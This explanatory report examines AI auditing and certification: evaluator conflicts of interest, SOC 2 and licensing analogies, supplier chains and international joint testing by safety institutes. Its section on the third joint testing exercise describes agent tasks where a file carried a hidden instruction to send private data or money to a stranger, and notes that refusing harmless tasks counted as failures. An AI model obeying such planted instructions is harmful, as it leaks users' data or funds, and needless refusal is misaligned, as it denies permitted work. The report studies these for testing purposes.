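Payment by issuers cannot fully explain why the ratings of mortgage securities failed, because issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, which held up much better. The mortgage securities were new and complicated, the data on past losses covered only a period of rising house prices, and the agencies' models badly underestimated how many loans could fail at once. An agency paid entirely by investors might have used the same models. The conflict of interest probably mattered mainly because the products were hard to judge, which left room for generous assumptions.

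Foundation models have much in common with those securities. They are new, few outsiders can check an assessor's work, and a handful of developers would supply most of the income from auditing the most advanced models.

The comparison with credit rating agencies has limits. Ratings can be checked against whether borrowers repay, but nobody has an equivalent count of failures for certified AI models. Regulators had also written ratings into their rules, so investors had to use them. Most AI certificates have no such force yet, although California's SB 813 lets an audit count as evidence in court. Because the ratings were public, people could later measure how wrong they had been, which outsiders can't do with a confidential SOC 2 report unless somebody leaks it.

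### Pressures on AI evaluators

AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs the companies to give it access to their models. If an evaluator publishes an embarrassing result, the developer may give it the next model a week before release instead of a month, or with fewer permissions. The developer need not give a reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was punishing the evaluator or was just short of time.

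An organisation that specialises in testing the most advanced models has perhaps ten possible clients, while an accounting firm has thousands. If the testing organisation loses the cooperation of one of its clients, it can no longer study a large part of its subject.

Non-profit evaluators also rely on a few funders. A donor can shape the work by funding some topics and not others, even without wishing to influence results. Government institutes instead face the risk that their funder may change its mind about what it wants to know, as CAISI's silence in 2026 suggests.

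An evaluator therefore tends to give up some independence in exchange for access. Working closely with a company lets it see more, but also gives it more to lose by offending the company. An evaluator that uses only the public version of a model can publish freely but may miss what matters most. To help readers judge how well an evaluator has managed this tradeoff, reports could include the contract terms on who could delay publication or remove passages, and state whether anyone did so.

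### The dispute over licensed verification organisations

Supporters of independent verification organisations, the private assessors that California will designate under SB 813, hope that licensing can offset some of these pressures. Andrew Freedman and Fathom, the non-profit he co-founded to promote the idea, argue that licensing can separate facts from politics. Elected officials would decide which outcomes a developer must achieve, and licensed experts would assess whether it had achieved them. The organisations could compete to find better methods, and the state could revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

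The separation works well for some questions. Experts can try to measure whether a model helps with one biological weapons request in 1,300, and it is up to the public to decide whether that rate is acceptable. But experts also have to decide which requests to test, how hard to attack the model and when to stop, and these choices affect the result. Political decisions would then be made in the technical details, where fewer people would notice them.

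Scholl, a critic of the proposal, replies that competition will reward speed and low cost. If developers can choose among licensed organisations, and all licences count equally in court, an organisation that finishes in three weeks will win business from one that takes three months.

The history of credit ratings gives Scholl some support. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings of company bonds rose and became worse at predicting default.

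SOC 2 is an even closer test because it already has most of the features supporters want. States license the accounting firms, a professional body sets the standards, the firms compete, and an oversight programme checks their work. Delve, a compliance vendor, advertised speed above everything else and grew to more than 1,700 customers. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) complains that bad audit firms kept their licences after people reported them several times. Probo is also a compliance vendor and has its own interest in the matter.

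Supporters could fairly answer that this is an argument for better supervision, not against licensing. A state agency could rerun some of each organisation's tests, find out which organisations were lax, and act on it. This would work only if the agency had enough staff and was willing to withdraw a licence from a firm that several large developers were using. The yearly reports that SB 813 requires would not be enough to identify lax organisations, because they can still describe excellent methods.

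### Limits on income and on changing sides

One remedy is to limit how much of an assessor's income can come from one client. European Union rules on auditing listed companies treat a client that supplies more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for three years running as a threat to the firm's independence.

The same limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI. If a specialist firm audited only the six companies that signed the White House accord, one or more of them would supply at least a sixth of the firm's income, which is above 15 per cent. A large accounting firm would easily meet the limit because AI work is a tiny share of its business. The rule could therefore exclude the people who know most about models. It would also have missed the problem alleged at Delve, where each client was small and the auditors depended on the platform, unless it counted together all the clients referred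 by one intermediary.

Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses, so that auditors don't judge their own past work or act leniently toward a future employer. California's AB 1405 sets a 12-month period for staff who worked on the subject of an audit. The drawback is serious in a field with so few experts. The person who best understands a developer's safeguards is often someone who recently built them, so a longer period makes the auditor more independent but less well informed.

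### Payment by someone else

Another remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally each plant hired its own auditor to measure its pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

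Under the old system, auditors reported many plants' pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a lenient report.

This is the best evidence that payment matters, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeated measurements. A second team can also remeasure a chimney more easily than it can repeat a month of attacks on a language model, which may have changed in the meantime.

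American lawmakers considered a similar change for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law replaced the board with a study, and issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

For AI, developers could pay a levy into a fund that a public body would use to hire assessors. The body would need to know which assessors were good, and developers would press it to choose lenient ones. Random assignment would reduce that pressure, but because only a few teams in the world are qualified, a developer might well be assigned one that had worked for it the year before.

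### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators can also agree among themselves on the conditions they will accept. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and how openly it reports the work.

A shared minimum standard such as AEF-1 helps an evaluator in negotiations. If Calder Models asks for the right to veto publication, a small evaluator may give in to keep its access, but it can refuse more easily if other evaluators would refuse too. However, a developer can go to an evaluator that has not adopted the standard, and most customers would not notice the difference between the two reports. An evaluator's claim to follow AEF-1 is also a first-party statement, the kind that outside assessment was supposed to replace.

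### Peer review

American accounting firms already inspect one another. A firm enrolled in the AICPA's programme must have a peer review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Another accounting firm looks at a sample of its work and reports on the quality.

The AICPA warned about the risks of compliance software well before the Delve case. MNCPA's *2024 Spring PR Prompts* (2024), from Minnesota's society of accountants, refers to a December 2022 alert about SOC examinations. One risk described in the alert was that auditors would rely too heavily on information from SOC 2 tools without testing whether the tools worked.

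*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes the more specific instructions that the AICPA gave its peer reviewers in May 2026. Looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the timetable seems unreasonable or other risks appear, the reviewer will probably need to compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work fails to meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or have an outsider review finished reports.

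A bank usually can't make this comparison, which would very likely have exposed reports like the leaked drafts. But it may come late. Pearlman explains in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then, the firm can truthfully describe itself as enrolled, and buyers may take that as a sign of quality. A new firm that signed ten reports a week could issue nearly 800 before anyone reviewed it. The same people could then start another firm.

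The firm under review also chooses and pays its reviewer, subject to approval, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the firm. The AICPA has responded by having a specialist re-examine some of the reviewers' conclusions.

Buyers can quickly check an auditor's name against the AICPA's *Peer Review Firm Terminations* (2026), which lists every firm expelled from the peer review programme since 2015. New York's oversight committee has found that other posted peer review information is late and sometimes inaccurate, according to the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026). The AICPA can discipline only its members and has to refer other firms to state boards or other authorities.

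### A public inspector

The strictest remedy is a public body that inspects auditors and that the auditors do not control. The United States created one for audits of listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Audit firms cannot choose their inspector or withhold its funding, which comes from fees on listed companies and brokers.

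In December 2025, the board's acting chair, George Botic, announced that preliminary results for that year showed fewer serious findings at the six largest American networks, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Journal of Accountancy later reported that cases where auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion fell significantly across the 2025 inspections. These falls could mean that audits improved or that inspectors were less demanding, and the counts alone don't show which.

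The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 reports, and no country has an equivalent body for auditors of AI models. The accreditation bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001 come closest, but they supervise certifiers of management systems rather than testers of models. State registers such as California's will do no more than list auditors.

An inspector for AI audits would need to be able to open any auditor's files, compare the reports on different developers and repeat some of the tests. That takes people who could earn far more at the companies whose auditors they would inspect. CAISI, with its $10 million a year, could not do it alongside its present work. Without such staff, inspectors would mostly check that the paperwork was complete. That check might not have caught the faulty reports in the Delve case, which followed the expected structure.

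## Relying on a certificate issued to another organisation

An auditor works for one client, but the people who rely on the result are often customers of that client's customers. Some are in another country or work for another government. A finding that was sound when signed can lose much of its value by the time it reaches them.

### A hospital and its suppliers

In this invented example, a hospital in Leeds buys an assistant that drafts discharge letters and answers nurses' questions about medicines. The vendor, Medlar, built the assistant on Calder 3. Medlar uses the model through Orrin Cloud, which hosts it for the developer, Calder Models. Each organisation could have good papers:

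| Organisation | Documents it might have | What they cover | What they leave to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Models | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and Northmere's certificate for Calder 3 | How the company manages AI; whether release 3.1 refuses English requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Whether the model's medical answers are correct; whether Orrin runs the release that Northmere tested |
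| Orrin Cloud | A SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The security of its data centres and hosting software | How its customers set up the service; anything the model writes |
| Medlar | A SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate | Medlar's own controls; the assistant as the testers saw it | Orrin's controls; the patient records and permissions that the hospital adds |
| The hospital | Its own assessment, if it does one | The assistant on its wards | Whatever it has to take on trust from the other three |

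Suppose one of Calder 3's misuse filters keeps blocking nurses' questions about fatal doses. Orrin lets its customers switch the filter off, and Medlar does so. Orrin's auditor finds that the switch works as described, and Medlar's auditor finds that two people approved the change, as Medlar's rules require. Northmere tested the model with the filters on, and Northmere's certificate becomes void if Calder Models changes them. But Medlar made this change, and nobody has to tell Northmere. Every document is still accurate, even though the hospital has lost a safeguard that Northmere tested.

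Nobody in the chain has checked whether the assistant gives the right dose, which is probably what the hospital most needs to know. The AIUC-1 testers came closest, because they tried to make the assistant invent facts. The hospital would still need a pharmacist to ask the assistant a few hundred realistic questions.

### How SOC 2 treats suppliers

If Medlar's service depends on controls at Orrin, accountants call Orrin a *subservice organisation*. Medlar's management chooses between two ways of dealing with Orrin in the SOC 2 report, according to an appendix on the US Department of Labor's website (2022).

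Under the *carve-out method*, the auditor leaves Orrin's controls out of the examination. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that Medlar's description must still cover the services Orrin performs and the types of control Medlar expects Orrin to have. It must also cover how Medlar monitors Orrin. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor tests controls at both companies and the opinion covers both. The description must show which company operates each control, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*.

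The hospital would learn more from an inclusive report, but is unlikely to get one. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page for users of compliance software, describes the inclusive method as "not commonly used". Orrin would have to open its data centres to the auditor of every customer that wanted such a report, and giving them all the same report of its own is easier.

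Because Medlar's report carves out Orrin, the hospital needs Orrin's report as well. Orrin may also have carved out suppliers of its own, such as the owner of a data centre building. A carve-out doesn't suggest that the supplier's controls are bad.

Whichever method Medlar chooses, its report lists *complementary user entity controls*, which a customer must carry out for the vendor's controls to work. For Medlar's assistant, these might include closing the accounts of staff who leave and reviewing every month who can open patient records. If the hospital does neither, a former nurse could still log in even though Medlar's clean report was accurate.

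Orrin's report contains such a list for Medlar, but the hospital may never see it. Schellman advises companies that carve out a supplier to check whether the supplier's auditor gave a clean opinion, whether any exceptions affect their own service, and whether they are carrying out the controls the supplier expects of them. The hospital could ask Medlar to answer these questions about Orrin in writing.

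The AICPA also offers an examination of an organisation's entire cybersecurity programme, and management cannot carve out any part of it. According to the US Department of Labor appendix, management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that other companies operate. The hospital's patients would probably hold it responsible for those controls too.

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors more specific guidance on the developer's part of the chain. They should obtain the developer's SOC 2 and ISO reports, if it has any, and confirm that these cover the places where it trains and deploys its models. They should also check that independent audits happen at least once a year and cover material changes, such as a new model architecture. An auditor who did this at Calder Models might notice that its certificates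 did not cover the copy of Calder 3 on Orrin's servers. However, the guidelines bind only those who have adopted them.

### How confidence shrinks along the chain

If the documents from each of the four organisations have a 95 per cent chance of being right about that organisation's part of the service, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, each organisation's documents would need to be right almost 99 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured how often such documents are wrong.

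In practice, errors are often connected. One firm may audit both Medlar and Orrin and misunderstand the same technology in both audits. Medlar's auditor may rely on Orrin's report and repeat its mistakes. The same false statement can appear in hundreds of reports that share standard text, as critics allege happened at Delve. A vendor that chooses its suppliers carelessly is probably careless about its own staff accounts too.

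The whole chain is more likely to be sound if errors in the four sets of documents tend to occur together. If the four sets were only ever wrong at the same time, all four would be right 95 per cent of the time. If no two were ever wrong together, the figure would be 80 per cent. The 81 per cent for independent links is therefore close to the worst case.

Connected errors make a second opinion less useful to a buyer. Suppose two assessors check Medlar's access controls, and each misses a serious fault 5 per cent of the time. If they work independently, both miss it in one case in 400. If the second assessor mostly reads the first one's report, both could miss it in as many as one case in 20. A shared error also affects many customers at once, because a fault in Calder 3 would affect every hospital that uses Medlar's assistant.

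The calculation leaves out gaps that can exist even when every document is right, as in the filter example. If each of the three links between the four organisations had a 90 per cent chance of having no such gap, the figure for the whole chain would fall from 81 to 59 per cent. The hospital would probably gain more by asking Medlar what it had changed in Orrin's service than by asking for another certificate.

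### Certificates that cross borders

Suppose Northmere's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from ANAB, the American accreditation body, while the hospital's purchasing staff know only UKAS, the British one. Accreditation bodies have agreed to recognise one another's work so that Northmere does not need a separate accreditation in every country.

The agreement depends on accreditation bodies inspecting one another. APAC (2026), the association of accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific region, normally requires a new applicant to have run its own accreditation work for at least three years and to have accredited at least two bodies in every field it applies for. Evaluators from other accreditation bodies study the applicant's documents, visit its offices and watch it assess a certifier. The evaluators' employers donate their time, and the body under evaluation pays their travel costs.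 The evaluation report is confidential, with limited exceptions, so the hospital can see that a body passed but usually not what the evaluators criticised.

Members then treat one another's results as equal to their own. HKAS, the Hong Kong accreditation service, states that its partners will recognise certificates it endorses as having "the same technical validity" as those they endorse themselves.

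IAF's *Scopes*, a page that the former international association of accreditation bodies left online when it closed, describes two levels of recognition. Two certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers follow the same general rulebook. They are "equivalent" if the certified companies also meet the same standard and that standard is on the association's list. ISO/IEC 27001 is on the list but ISO/IEC 42001 is not. IAF's *GA Resolutions* record that members added standards for anti-bribery, compliance and carbon footprints in the association's last year, and recommended that its successor, Global ACI, carry over the existing list.

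It is unclear whether Global ACI added AI management during 2026. A summary by APAC (2026) already lists AI management systems among the fields its regional arrangement covers. ANAB belongs to that region but UKAS belongs to the European group, so an American-accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have weaker formal standing in Leeds than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from the same firm.

Even full recognition does not oblige a hospital to accept a certificate. According to the German accreditation body DAkkS (2026), mutual recognition follows only where a country's law or a contract refers to the arrangement. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) reproduces Global ACI's recommended wording for such references, which requires the certifier's accreditation body to be a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". A hospital that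 used this wording in a tender for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before the arrangement covered that standard might exclude every bidder.

### Why BSI has three accreditations

The British certifier BSI obtained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB in March 2026, although it already had accreditation from UKAS and from RvA in the Netherlands. BSI (2026) explains the addition on commercial grounds, as a way to give "the US market and beyond" confidence in its certificates, and mentions no rule that required a third accreditation. DQS, a German certifier, presents its ANAB accreditation as enough to make its certificates internationally recognised.

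Both companies may be right about their customers, since buyers tend to trust the accreditation body they know. Certifiers also have reason to seek marks from several accreditation bodies, because the status of ISO/IEC 42001 in the worldwide arrangement is uncertain.

Accreditation bodies also started at different times and did not all use the same rules. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) dates its programme from February 2025, five months before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for auditors of AI management systems. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the British body has finished its pilot and now applies ISO/IEC 42006. ANAB applies it too, along with its own Accreditation Rule 59. The requirements are converging, so BSI's extra accreditations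 may matter less in a few years.

### Joint tests by safety institutes

Government safety institutes have no arrangement like this for their test results, but they have tried to check whether their results agree. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in October and November 2024.

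The conditions were about as favourable as possible. The teams used well-known public tests, could all obtain the model, and had experts who met every week. The first test consisted of school-level maths word problems. The second was a reading test that included questions with no answer in the passage, to see whether the model would make one up. The third covered 14 languages, but the network reported only the American team's run of it, so the table compares the teams on the first two.

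| Team | Maths problems answered correctly | Reading test score (out of 100) | How the team ran the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after corrections | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions and no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, and the model reasoned step by step |

The largest gap in maths was 6.5 percentage points. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how long it let the model reason. After they corrected for this, the scores were within two points of each other.

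The reading test scores differed by more than nine points because the American team had put more work into its instructions and got more out of the model, not because of a mistake. If a certificate had required a score of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. The British and American teams gave margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, far too small to account for the gap. Such margins cover only chance variation within one method, so a reader who takes them as the whole uncertainty will trust the score too much.

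A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise, on agents, had two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). Nine members took part in the exercise, but not the United States, which had helped to lead the first one.

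In the fraud and leaks strand, the testers gave two models about 160 tasks, written in English and translated into eight other languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real harm could result. Two other models judged the results, and people then checked the judgements.

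AISI reports that the agents passed only about 40 per cent of the time in English. The best pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. Pass rates had reached about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, but AISI warns that the exercises used different models and topics. The failures were not necessarily all harmful, because the testers also counted refusing a harmless task as a failure.

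This exercise cannot show how far the institutes' results differ, because Singapore ran the main tests in this strand and the other institutes mostly translated tasks and checked answers in their own languages. Seah and colleagues say they wanted to improve testing methods, not to rate models. They call the two agents Model A and Model B, so a hospital could not use the results.

No government appears to have agreed to accept another institute's result in place of its own test. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly, so neither was relying on a test it had no part in. There is also little to recognise so far, because the institutes do not issue passes. Neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to undergo their tests, so a foreign result could not release a developer from any duty.

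### The Common Criteria precedent

Governments accept one another's findings about the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, using an international standard called Common Criteria. The maker states what a particular version of the product should protect against, a licensed laboratory tests it, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Around 30 countries belong to an arrangement under which they accept certificates issued by other members. Some members issue none themselves, which would suit a country that cannot afford its own AI institute.

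Members of the Common Criteria arrangement used to recognise certificates up to level four of the seven assurance levels. In 2014 they limited recognition mainly to certificates at the two lowest levels and to evaluations that follow detailed requirements the members have written together for that type of product. They wanted laboratories in different countries to be able to reproduce one another's results. A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate if national security is at stake.

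Buyers often misread these certificates. The assurance level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. The certificate covers one version in one configuration, so an ordinary security update can leave a customer running a version that isn't certified. Certificates for foundation models would have both problems, and the models change more often than smart cards do.

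If safety institutes followed this route, they would have to write shared test requirements for one risk at a time. Misuse for hacking might be a good place to start, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. National security would be a bigger obstacle than it has been for firewalls. A government may not want to explain how it tests whether a model can help build a weapon, and others would find it hard to accept a result without knowing how the test was done.

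### What stops people from reusing a report

Confidentiality is the most immediate obstacle. Orrin gives its SOC 2 report to customers who agree not to pass it on. Medlar is a customer but the hospital is not, so Medlar may have to summarise the report, leaving the hospital to rely on a vendor's account of its own supplier. Reports on AI developers present a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders only a summary or redacted version, but would let company boards and, in some cases, regulators read the full report. A hospital regulator with access to the full report could at least warn hospitals about a serious problem.

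A reader who obtains the report may have no claim against the auditor if it is wrong. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on the certified accounts of a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim against the auditors. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that auditors would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American states have since allowed claims from a limited group of people the auditor knew would rely on the work.

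English law, which would probably apply in Leeds, is also cautious. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who bought its shares after reading the accounts. A hospital unknown to Northmere would have a weak case if it relied on the certificate for Calder 3. The hospital could ask Northmere for a *reliance letter*, in which an assessor agrees that a named outsider may rely on its work, usually up to a fixed sum. Otherwise, the hospital's best protection is its contract with Medlar, in which Medlar can promise that its suppliers' certificates are current and cover the service. However, Medlar is a start-up and might not be able to pay much if it broke that promise.

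Differences between standards also limit reuse. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a standard to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with the AI Act. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but CEPA says the two are not interchangeable because the European standard covers specific legal duties. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, which large ones can afford but small vendors may not be able to. If Medlar wanted to sell a high-risk product in the EU, an auditor could reuse some of the evidence behind its ISO certificate, such as records of risk assessments, but would still have to judge it against the European requirements.

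An assessor may also lack the access needed to repeat a test. AISI tests some models before release and with their cyber safeguards off, by agreement with the developers. An institute without such an agreement can test only the public version, and if it gets a milder result, nobody can tell from the two reports whether the safeguards worked or the second team was less skilled. The American government's classified tests are even harder to compare, since other governments may not be able to see the questions. A model with public weights avoids most of these difficulties, which is probably one reason the institutes chose Llama for their first joint test.
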